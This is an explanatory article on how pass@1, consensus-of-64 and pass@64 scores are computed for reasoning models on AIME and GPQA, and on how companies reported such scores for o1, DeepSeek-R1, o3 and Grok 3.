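# Consensus-of-64 scores for reasoning models on competition mathematics: what o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reported and what the numbers mean

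## What do pass@1 and cons@64 measure, and why does voting raise a score?

A consensus-of-64 score, written cons@64 or maj@64, is a language model's accuracy on a test when the model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. AI companies published many such scores in 2024 and 2025 for reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually also reported pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt. The two scores can differ considerably. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's o1 model, reported that o1 averaged 74% on a mathematics exam with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts.

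### The exam

That exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives students three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong answers. Students who took the 2024 exams averaged between five and six points.

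Through 2026 the MAA normally held two exams a year, AIME I on the main date and AIME II for students who could not make it. A student may sit only one of them, but AI developers usually pool the two. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version of the test for language models, contains 30 problems, 15 from each exam. One problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points. (The MAA is dropping the second exam in 2027, so that year will supply only 15.)

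AIME answers suit voting because each is a single integer, so it is easy to tell whether two answers match. Voting on proofs would be harder, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a sentence, and it is hard to say what the "most common" proof would be. AIME also has a thousand possible answers, so mistakes can spread across many values, whereas on a four-option multiple-choice test every mistake must fall on one of three options.

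### Three scores from the same samples

Call one complete, independently generated attempt at a problem a sample. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct. Running the exam once would give a noisy estimate of it, so developers draw many samples per problem and average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the formula

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

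where $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th sample is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score for the exam is the mean of this over all problems. DeepSeek used $k = 64$ for the AIME, which means that its pass@1 figure rests on 64 samples per problem, just as a cons@64 figure does. "One attempt" describes what the number estimates and says nothing about how much computation went into the estimate.

For the consensus score, let $a_1, \dots, a_{64}$ be the final answers of the 64 samples. The vote picks

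$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer with the highest count, and cons@64 is the share of problems on which $\hat{a}$ is correct.

Pass@64 is more generous: it is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 samples is correct. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex programming model. Draw $n \ge k$ samples for a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

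$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, which is DeepSeek's average. With $n = k = 64$ it is 1 if any sample is right and 0 otherwise. The estimator assumes independent samples and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$ (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026), so a pass@64 figure from a single batch of 64 is rough. Putting the observed pass@1 into $1 - (1 - \text{pass@1})^k$ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average.

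Cons@k can never exceed pass@k on the same samples, because if the winning answer is correct, at least one sample gave it, and the problem counts for pass@k too. Pass@k also counts problems where a correct answer appears but loses the vote. A model that guessed at random among the thousand possible AIME answers would score 0.1% on both pass@1 and cons@64, but about 6% on pass@64. Cons@k can be higher or lower than pass@1.

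### The vote, step by step

The evaluator first draws the samples with some randomness. DeepSeek set the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely next one, to 0.6 and capped each output at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the 64 samples would be nearly identical, so voting would be pointless. DeepSeek also wanted to avoid greedy decoding because it made models with long outputs repeat themselves more.

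DeepSeek prompts the model to put its final answer in a box, and a program then extracts that answer and ignores the reasoning. A sample that hits the length cap before reaching an answer counts as wrong for pass@1. It does less harm in a vote because it adds no votes to a wrong answer.

The program then counts how many samples gave each answer and selects the most common one. The winner needs only a plurality, although people call this a majority vote. For example, 20 samples out of 64 are enough if no other answer has more than 19.

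Evaluators break ties in different ways. *BloomWise* (2024), a paper on prompting methods, takes whichever tied answer came first, while others choose arbitrarily. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no tie rule for its cons@64 scores. The rule seldom matters with 64 samples, though a single tie can move the score by 3.3 points on a 30-problem exam. With two samples, the vote changes nothing if they agree and picks one at random if they disagree, so the expected score is exactly pass@1 and voting can help only with three or more samples.

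Voting needs no answer key until the final grading step, so anyone could run the same vote on a problem that nobody has solved. But pass@64 needs the key to identify which of the 64 samples was correct.

### Why correct answers tend to win

The method predates reasoning models. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), calling it self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. They drew 40 samples per question from several models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with one greedy answer to 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the sample did not improve on simple counting, as the best weighting scored 74.1%. Wang and colleagues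 state that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, or some way to decide whether two open-ended answers agree.

Three months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported such votes as maj1@k for Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. The largest Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH, a collection of school and competition problems, with one greedy answer and 50.3% with a vote among 64 answers. MATH answers can be fractions and roots, so the evaluators needed algebra software to recognise that $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ are the same answer. AIME answers are integers, so they can be compared directly.

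Both papers measured how much voting improved on a single greedy answer. DeepSeek's pass@1 is an average over random samples, so the 2022 gains and the later ones are measured from slightly different baselines.

The three kinds of score can differ widely. On MATH, a smaller Minerva model scored 27.6% with one greedy answer, 43.4% with a vote among 256 samples, and 84.5% when one correct sample in 256 was enough. The last figure overstates the model's ability. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems where the vote had failed but a single sample had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached it through faulty reasoning.

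### What happens as the votes pile up

Wang's hypothesis is about what models tend to do. The arithmetic of the vote needs no hypothesis. Take one problem, and let $p_1$ be the probability that a sample ends in the correct answer, by whatever route, and $p_2, p_3, \dots$ the probabilities of the various wrong answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) has a proof that, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how fast. If the correct answer is the likeliest, then with $k$ samples

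$$\Pr(\text{vote correct}) \ge 1 - \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-k(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_j})^2}.$$

If a single sample is more likely to give some wrong answer $j$ (probability $p_j$) than the correct one (probability $p_1$), the chance that a vote over $k$ samples is right is below $e^{-k(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p_1})^2}$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

As the number of samples grows, the chance that voting gets a problem right approaches 1 if the model's most frequent answer (its modal answer) is correct and 0 if it is wrong, barring exact ties. So cons@k approaches the share of problems whose modal answer is correct.

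How close 64 samples come to that limit depends on the margin between the two most common answers. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the most common wrong answer 25% of the time, a vote among 64 samples still goes wrong about three times in ten. Most problems seem to have a wider margin. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that on MATH, a vote among 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy they got with very large numbers of samples. Pass@k kept rising because it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even when the correct answer is too rare to win a vote.

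### Three problems worked through

Suppose an exam has three problems. The model solves Problem A 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. It solves Problem B 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, perhaps because the wording is misleading. It solves Problem C 95% of the time.

| | Correct in one sample (pass@1) | Most common wrong answer | Correct in a vote of 64 (cons@64) | At least one correct in 64 (pass@64) |
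|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 40% | at most 10% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 30% | 50% | about 3% | nearly 100% |
| Problem C | 95% | at most 5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Average | 55% | | about 68% | nearly 100% |

The bound is enough for Problem A. Since $(\sqrt{0.4} - \sqrt{0.1})^2 = 0.1$, each rival at 10% contributes $e^{-6.4}$, or about 0.0017, and there can be at most six of them. For Problem B, the bound shows only that the vote is right less than 20% of the time, and the 3% comes from the distribution of the counts. The wrong answer leads by about 13 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the correct answer rarely wins.

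Voting raises the score on Problem A by 60 points and on Problem C by 5 but lowers it on Problem B by 27, so the average rises from 55% to 68%. With more than 64 samples, the score on Problem B would fall from 3% to zero, bringing the average down to 67%.

The gain depends on how a model's correct answers are spread across the problems. A model that always solved 55% of the problems and never solved the rest would score 55% on both measures, because voting can't help when every sample is right or every sample is wrong. Large gains come from problems like A, where the model is right less than half the time but gives many different wrong answers.

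### When more votes lower the score

Voting can also lower the total score on a test with enough problems like B. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) ran votes with GPT-3.5 on several question sets, all posed as multiple choice, and found that accuracy often rose at first and then dropped as they added samples. On a set of 500 factual claims, each with four possible verdicts, accuracy peaked and then declined as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000. For one of those claims, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost certainly pick the wrong verdict.

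Accuracy rises before it falls because the majority answer settles with fewer votes when the model strongly favors one answer than when it is nearly split. Chen and colleagues simulated questions with two possible answers, including easy ones that the model gets right 85% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 40% of the time. In an even mix of the two, a single sample is right 62.5% of the time. Three votes raise that to about 65%, since accuracy improves faster on the easy questions than it declines on the hard ones. With 65 votes, the majority answer is right on almost all the easy questions but wrong on almost all the hard ones, and accuracy falls to about 52%.

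Wrong answers can spread over more values on the AIME than on a multiple-choice test, so reversals of this kind should be rarer there, though still possible on a single problem. OpenAI's published scores for o1 may show one on the biology questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, where o1 scored 69.2% on pass@1 and 68.4% on cons@64. This is weak evidence because the published vote scores are consistent with a set of just 19 questions, where one question is worth more than five points.

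## How much did 64 votes add for o1 and DeepSeek-R1?

On the 2024 AIME, a vote among 64 samples added 8.9 points to o1's score and 6.9 points to R1's. That is two or three more problems out of 30, and it removed about a third of each model's errors. Some smaller models gained far more, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, gained very little.

The table lists the models in order of single-sample accuracy. The scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o1-preview (an early version of o1) come from the appendix to OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama, open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The scores for these distilled models come from *DeepSeek-R1*, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. R1's own consensus score appeared later, in the supplement to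 the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 | Gain in points | Gain in problems (of 30) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 33% |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 12.1 | 3.6 | 22% |
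| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 60% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 | 8.3 | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 34% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 56% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 39% |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 35% |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 34% |

A single vote on 30 problems should give a whole number of correct answers. Most of the consensus scores fit this (83.3% is 25 problems and 86.7% is 26), but GPT-4o's 13.4% and the 1.5B model's 52.7% do not. The companies may have averaged several votes or split the credit for ties. GPT-4o's score without voting is also uncertain, because OpenAI gives it as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix. If it was 12%, voting added only 1.4 points.

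### Why the middle of the table gains most

Let $s_i$ be the share of the 64 samples that are correct on problem $i$. If the correct answer wins the vote, the problem adds 1 to the consensus count but only $s_i$ to the pass@1 count, so voting gains $1 - s_i$. If the correct answer loses, voting forfeits $s_i$. Over the whole exam,

$$\text{cons@64} - \text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{30}\left[\sum_{\text{won}} (1 - s_i) - \sum_{\text{lost}} s_i\right].$$

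GPT-4o's consensus answer was correct on only about four problems, so the first sum has few terms. R1's was correct on 26, but most of its samples on those problems were also correct, so each term is small. Voting adds the most when the consensus answer is correct on many problems where many of the individual samples are wrong.

The distilled 7B model had a pass@1 of 55.5%, equivalent to 16.7 of the 30 problems, but it got 25 right by majority vote. Its samples on those 25 problems were right at most two-thirds of the time on average, even assuming it never solved the other five, and the wrong answers were outvoted. Its consensus score matched o1's, although o1 was 19 points ahead on single samples.

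The gain from voting doesn't depend only on pass@1. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 50.0% in DeepSeek's tests, almost the same as the distilled Llama 8B. Voting raised QwQ to 60.0% (18 problems) and the Llama model to 80.0% (24 problems). QwQ gained less because its correct samples were concentrated on fewer problems.

Training may be part of the reason. DeepSeek trained its distilled models only on examples to imitate, without reinforcement learning. When it trained a 32B Qwen model by reinforcement learning, voting added 13 points (47.0% to 60.0%), less than half of what the distilled 7B and 8B models gained. Reinforcement learning could make a model more likely to repeat the same answer to a problem, whether right or wrong. But these models also differ in size and starting point, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

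The *Nature* supplement reports further GPT-4o results on 366 problems from 2024 competitions. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of them, writing an average of 711 tokens per attempt. A vote among 16 samples barely improved on that, although 16 attempts used about 11,400 tokens. R1 solved 61.8% in a single attempt, with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on one another, and that a model without reasoning training rarely goes back to correct itself.

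The second half of that explanation is more convincing than the first, because R1's 64 samples are just as independent of one another and voting helps R1. GPT-4o's trouble on these problems is that it seldom gives the right answer often enough for that answer to win the vote.

### The problems R1 still missed

R1's pass@64 on the 2024 exam was 90.0%, meaning that at least one of its 64 samples was correct on 27 of the 30 problems. Voting chose the correct answer on 26 of those 27. The other three problems had no correct samples, so no method of choosing among the samples could have solved them.

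If all three of R1's scores come from the same samples, they also show how often R1 was right on the 26 problems where the vote was correct. Its pass@1 equals an average of 23.9 problems solved per run. On the one problem where the right answer appeared but lost the vote, at most half the samples can have been correct, so the other 26 contributed between 23.4 and 23.9 to that average. That is an accuracy of 90% to 92%, which means voting mostly corrected occasional errors on problems that R1 normally solved.

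OpenAI also drew 1,000 samples per problem from o1 and, instead of taking a vote, reranked them with a learned scoring function, a model trained to predict which solutions are right. This raised the score to 93%, an average of 27.8 problems out of 30, compared with 25 for the vote among 64.

Going from a vote among 64 samples to a reranking of 1,000 changed both the number of samples and the method of selection. OpenAI didn't publish scores for a vote among 1,000 samples or a reranking of 64, so we can't tell from its figures how much each change contributed. The extra votes probably contributed little, since 64 samples are usually enough to find the model's most common answer.

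Later experiments kept the samples fixed and changed only how the final answer was selected. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to check solutions for errors. They drew 64 solutions per AIME 2025 problem from the distilled Qwen 32B, had the checker examine each one 64 times, and weighted each vote by the share of checks the solution passed. Accuracy reached 73.3%, 6.7 points above an unweighted vote.

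*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a similar gain with 128 samples per problem. A trained scorer rated each sample, the lower-scoring half was discarded, and the remaining votes were weighted by score. This put Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 7.9 points above a plain vote on the 2024 AIME. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting votes by the model's own probabilities did not help, so training the scorer seems to matter.

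These results make it likely that much of o1's extra ten points came from the scoring function. How the scores are used also matters. When Wu and colleagues took the top-scoring solution, its advantage over a plain vote faded as they added samples, while the weighted vote's advantage remained. OpenAI did not describe its scoring function or how it chose the final answer.

### Two figures for R1-Zero

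DeepSeek also reported a 64-vote score for R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. In the January 2025 paper, R1-Zero scored 71.0% on pass@1 and 86.7% on cons@64. It was about three points behind o1 on single samples and one problem ahead after the vote.

The *Nature* version has a higher pass@1 of 77.9% but the same consensus score of 86.7%. With those figures, voting adds 8.8 points instead of 15.7 and removes 40% of the errors instead of 54%.

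Random variation probably doesn't explain the change in pass@1. Even with only 16 samples per problem, the standard error on these 30 problems would be at most about two points, and the two figures are 6.9 points apart. DeepSeek may have tested a different version of the model or changed the settings.

Pass@1 can rise that much while the consensus score stays the same, since more of the samples can be right without changing which answer wins. But the number of votes may also have changed. The January paper labels the figure cons@64, while Guo and colleagues refer to cons@16 in the caption of their chart of R1-Zero's accuracy, so the 8.8-point gain may come from 16 votes. Because R1-Zero's gain depends on the version of the paper, any citation of it should specify which one.

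### Almost no gain on GPQA Diamond

o1 gained much less from voting on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Its pass@1 there was 77.3%, close to its 74.4% on the AIME, but 64 votes raised it only to 78.0%. That removed 3% of its errors, compared with 35% on the AIME.

The gain on GPQA may be small partly because the questions are multiple choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. Another possible reason is that o1 was more consistent on GPQA, giving the same answer nearly every time whether it was right or wrong. Average scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

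In OpenAI's appendix, o1-preview also overtakes o1 with consensus voting, by 78.3% to 78.0%. This is probably an error. Each overall score should be the average of the biology, chemistry and physics scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. Weights of 19, 93 and 86 questions reproduce the overall pass@1 scores of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. For the consensus scores, the same weights reproduce GPT-4o's overall figure but not those of o1-preview and o1.

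| GPQA Diamond, cons@64 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.2 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Chemistry | 43.0 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Physics | 68.6 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Overall, calculated from the subjects | 56.1 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Overall, as published | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

The 78.3% published for o1-preview is the figure implied by o1's subject scores, so it may be in the wrong column. If the subject scores are right, voting added about one point for each of the two reasoning models, and o1 stays about four points ahead. GPT-4o gained 5.5 points from a pass@1 of 50.6%, which fits the AIME pattern of larger gains when pass@1 is in the middle of the range.

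### Less to gain as models improved

By April 2025 some single-sample scores were so high that voting could add almost nothing. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with single samples and 100% with eight votes. Voting therefore added about a seventh of a problem. o4-mini could run Python programs during the exam, which makes many AIME problems easier, and OpenAI warned against comparing the result with scores obtained without tools.

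Models without tools soon scored nearly as high. Wu and colleagues tested several open-weight models on the 2025 exam with eight votes per problem. Voting raised the score of R1's May 2025 update from 87.1% to 88.3%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 92.3% to 93.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 95.4% to 96.7%. The distilled 7B model from early 2025 gained 10.1 points, and the distilled 32B model gained 7.9.

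Using eight votes instead of 64 explains only part of the difference from the earlier gains. Wu and colleagues' results imply that 64 votes add about 11 points for the distilled 32B model, so the first eight provide roughly three-quarters of the gain.

The newer models still had errors to fix. The updated R1 found the right answer at least once in eight samples on 29 of the 30 problems, while the plain vote scored 26.5 (Wu and colleagues split the credit for ties). Weighting the votes with their checker raised R1's score to 90.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, the weighted vote reached 96.7%, which equalled its pass@8, the highest score any selection method could have achieved with those samples.

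The best models have since come close to a perfect score on the exam with single samples. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which averages eight runs over the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, o1 scored 71.5% and R1 74.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led in April 2026 with 98.1%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

Voting cannot raise a score of 100%, which some newer models have reached. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported that the model scored 100% on the 2025 exam without tools. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the 2026 exam, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 99.2%.

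Attention has moved to harder contests. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect score by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Contestants there have to write proofs, so a model can't choose its answer by voting on a final integer.

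## Can the published scores be compared?

The o1 and R1 scores on the 2024 AIME are reasonably comparable, because OpenAI and DeepSeek both reported single-sample scores and votes among 64 samples separately, on the same 30 problems. The o3 and Grok 3 scores are harder to compare. OpenAI's chart for the o3 preview in December 2024 gave no sample counts, and xAI's chart for the Grok 3 launch in February 2025 put a score from a vote among 64 samples next to a rival's single-sample score.

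### How o3 got 96.7%

OpenAI previewed o3, o1's successor, in a livestream on December 20, 2024. In *Live blog*, Willison (2024) recorded the 2024 AIME scores from the chart as it appeared: 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two are the consensus scores from September. Willison recorded no consensus label or number of samples for the chart.

The science chart beside it used the same column of the September results. It showed o1-preview at 78.3% and o1 at 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, repeating the o1-preview figure that is probably a mistake.

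The 96.7% reported for o3 probably comes from a single graded answer per problem, either one vote or one run. It equals 29 problems out of 30, and an average over many samples would match a whole number of problems only about one time in 33. A vote is more likely than a single run, since the two scores charted beside it came from votes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also noted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that o3's rating of 2727 on the programming site Codeforces, announced the same day, came from a vote of undisclosed size.

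How much o3 improved on o1 depends on how OpenAI produced o3's 96.7%. If the score came from a plain vote, the right comparison is o1's 83.3%, and the gain is 13 points, or four problems. If OpenAI chose among o3's samples with a learned scoring function, as it had once done for o1, the right comparison is o1's 93%, and the gain is about one problem. If the score came from a single run, the right comparison is o1's single-sample 74.4%, and the gain is 22 points.

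When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it led with single-sample scores. OpenAI reported that o3 with a Python interpreter scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with one sample and 100% with eight votes. In a later chart, OpenAI reported that the released model scored 95.2% with tools on the 2024 exam. That is within half a problem of the 96.7% in the December chart, which used the same exam, but the released model had access to Python.

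These later scores can't show how OpenAI obtained the December score, because the model had changed. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and able to read images, and that it had less test-time compute available.

Results from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, show how far apart the preview and released versions of o3 could be. On ARC-AGI-1, its first set of puzzles, the preview scored 76% with 6 samples per task and 88% with 1,024. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Some of that gap may come from training, since OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

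### The two bars for FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced a score for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* shows that OpenAI's chart compared o3's 25.2% with a previous best of 2.0%. But o3's bar was dark up to about 7% and light from there up to 25%, and OpenAI did not explain the two shades at the time.

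In OpenAI's September charts, solid bars showed single-sample scores and shaded bars showed the result of a vote among 64 samples, so many viewers would have read this bar the same way. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Models* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying on the livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". That could equally mean a vote or much longer reasoning.

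Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025) described this in *OpenAI's o3* as worse than the result OpenAI had originally stated. The score is lower than the light bar but slightly higher than the dark one. If the dark bar was a single attempt under ordinary conditions, the two tests roughly agree.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the February 2025 version had 290. On tests of that size, chance could easily produce the difference between 7% and 10%, but not plausibly the difference between 10% and 25%. Epoch AI suggests that the larger difference may have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and submit answers), more test-time compute or a different subset of the problems.

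A similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, suggests that voting may not have been the main cause. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, and called the figure provisional. Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model. A first-attempt score doesn't include a vote among separate attempts, so something else in OpenAI's setup must explain most of the 21-point gap.

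*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office, reports that o3-mini scored only 20% with eight tries per problem, well below the 32% it reached in one attempt with Python. It also cites Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who said that OpenAI's results used far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. o3's 25% may also have come from this longer reasoning.

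### The Grok 3 dispute

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's new model had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an exam then only a week old. The text labels this as cons@64, "our highest level of test-time compute". xAI's chart also had single-sample scores for its two models, and it set both kinds of score beside o3-mini at high effort. The figures below are those in Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

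| 2025 AIME | One sample | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | none given |

An OpenAI employee complained on X that xAI was comparing its models' consensus scores with o3-mini's single-sample score. That score was more than nine points above Grok 3's single-sample score but almost seven points below Grok 3's consensus score. Voting also reversed the order of xAI's models, because it added 16 points to Grok 3's score and only about 9 to Grok 3 mini's.

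Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had drawn such charts, most recently on January 31, when its AIME chart for o3-mini used gray shading for a majority vote among 64 samples. Data Phoenix objects that OpenAI had used the shading for the opposite purpose. OpenAI's chart showed that o3-mini with one sample beat the older o1 even when o1 had a majority vote among 64, so the vote favored the model OpenAI was trying to beat.

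Data Phoenix is right about that chart, but Babuschkin could have cited a better example. In the o3 preview, OpenAI showed what were probably consensus scores without saying so, whereas xAI named its method in the text. xAI's comparison was still more misleading, because the o3 chart most likely compared consensus scores with each other, while xAI's headline figure beat o3-mini only by using 64 samples.

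Lambert raised a different problem in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*: without exact details, nobody outside the companies knew how much computation went into each score on these charts. Giving every model the same number of samples doesn't solve this, because samples vary widely in length. Lambert calculated from ARC Prize's token counts that the o3 preview wrote about 55,000 tokens per sample on the visual puzzles. R1 averaged under 9,000 on competition mathematics. The tasks are different, but a single sample from one model can clearly take as much computation as several from another.

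### Settings that have to match

DeepSeek published enough detail for others to repeat its test. It reported using 64 samples, a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,768 tokens and a top-p of 0.95, which means the model chooses each next token from only the most likely candidates that together hold 95% of the probability.

Like temperature, top-p affects how much the samples differ. At very low settings the samples are so similar that voting can correct little, and at very high settings individual samples get worse. A company could therefore choose settings that suit either the vote or single samples, so a fair measure of the gain from voting has to use the same settings for both.

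Scores also depend on reasoning effort. OpenAI offered o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On mathematics, o3-mini roughly matched o1-mini at low effort and o1 at medium effort, and it did better than both at high effort. These labels have no common scale, so "high" on another company's model may mean a very different amount of reasoning.

A token or time limit can leave answers unfinished, and the score depends on how those are counted. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because o3 answered too few tasks. It also found that weaker settings were less likely to solve the missing tasks than the answered ones, so the 82% was probably inflated.

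Token limits also differ widely between tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a million tokens per problem, about 30 times DeepSeek's limit for the AIME. The million includes what the model reads, and the model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. The test also lets the model run Python throughout.

Scores are comparable only if the models took the same exam. AIME questions and answers become public soon after the contest, so later models may have seen them in training. Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* calls it suspicious that models did significantly better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one. But Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), written within about a week of the new exam, found performance in line with the year before.

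OpenAI's figures don't show a consistent advantage for the older exam either. o3-mini scored 87.3% on the 2024 exam and 86.5% on the 2025 exam, while o3 with tools rose from 95.2% to 98.4%. Leaked answers could explain a drop from one year to the next, but so could harder problems. Neither leaks nor difficulty would skew a comparison between two models that took the same exam and couldn't have seen it in training.

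A test can change while keeping its name. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed many FrontierMath problems after finding errors in 42% of the set, so scores from before and after that update are scores on different tests.

Finally, some companies may repeat the vote and average the results, while others appear to report one vote. xAI reported 90.8% for Grok 3 mini, which is 27.25 problems out of 30, and 95.8% for the same model on the 2024 exam, which is 28.75. The quarters could come from averaging four votes or from splitting the credit for ties. The consensus scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model aren't whole numbers of problems either.

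### What 30 problems can show

Suppose every setting matches. The exam is still short, and another 30 problems of the same kind would give a different score. For a model that solves a share $p$ of such problems, the standard error on an exam of $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{30}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points for a score like o1's 83%. A 95% interval would run roughly 13 points in either direction.

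Drawing more samples per problem doesn't reduce this error, because the samples all come from the same 30 problems. It only reduces the variation between runs of the same exam. For a model with a pass@1 of 83%, that variation is at most 7 points with one sample per problem, 3.4 points with four and 0.9 points with 64. So DeepSeek could state R1's pass@1 on the 2024 exam quite precisely and still be unsure how R1 would do on another equally difficult exam.

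The score from a single vote can also vary from run to run. If the two leading answers to one problem are equally likely to win, that problem alone adds a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Two such problems together add 2.4 points. Averaging several votes removes most of this variation.

Comparing two models on the same exam is somewhat easier, because only the problems that one model solves and the other misses matter. Suppose the o3 preview solved all 25 problems that o1's vote got right, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four problems would be equally likely to favor either model, and all four would favor the same one one time in eight. That is some evidence of a difference, but it falls short of the usual standard of one in 20. The evidence is weaker still if o3's single miss was a problem that o1 solved.

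The same reasoning makes Grok 3's lead look very small. Its vote got 28 problems right, against an average of 26 for o3-mini. Even if o3-mini solved no problem that Grok 3 missed, a two-problem gap would arise half the time between equally good models. Chance could therefore explain the whole lead even if the comparison had been fair.

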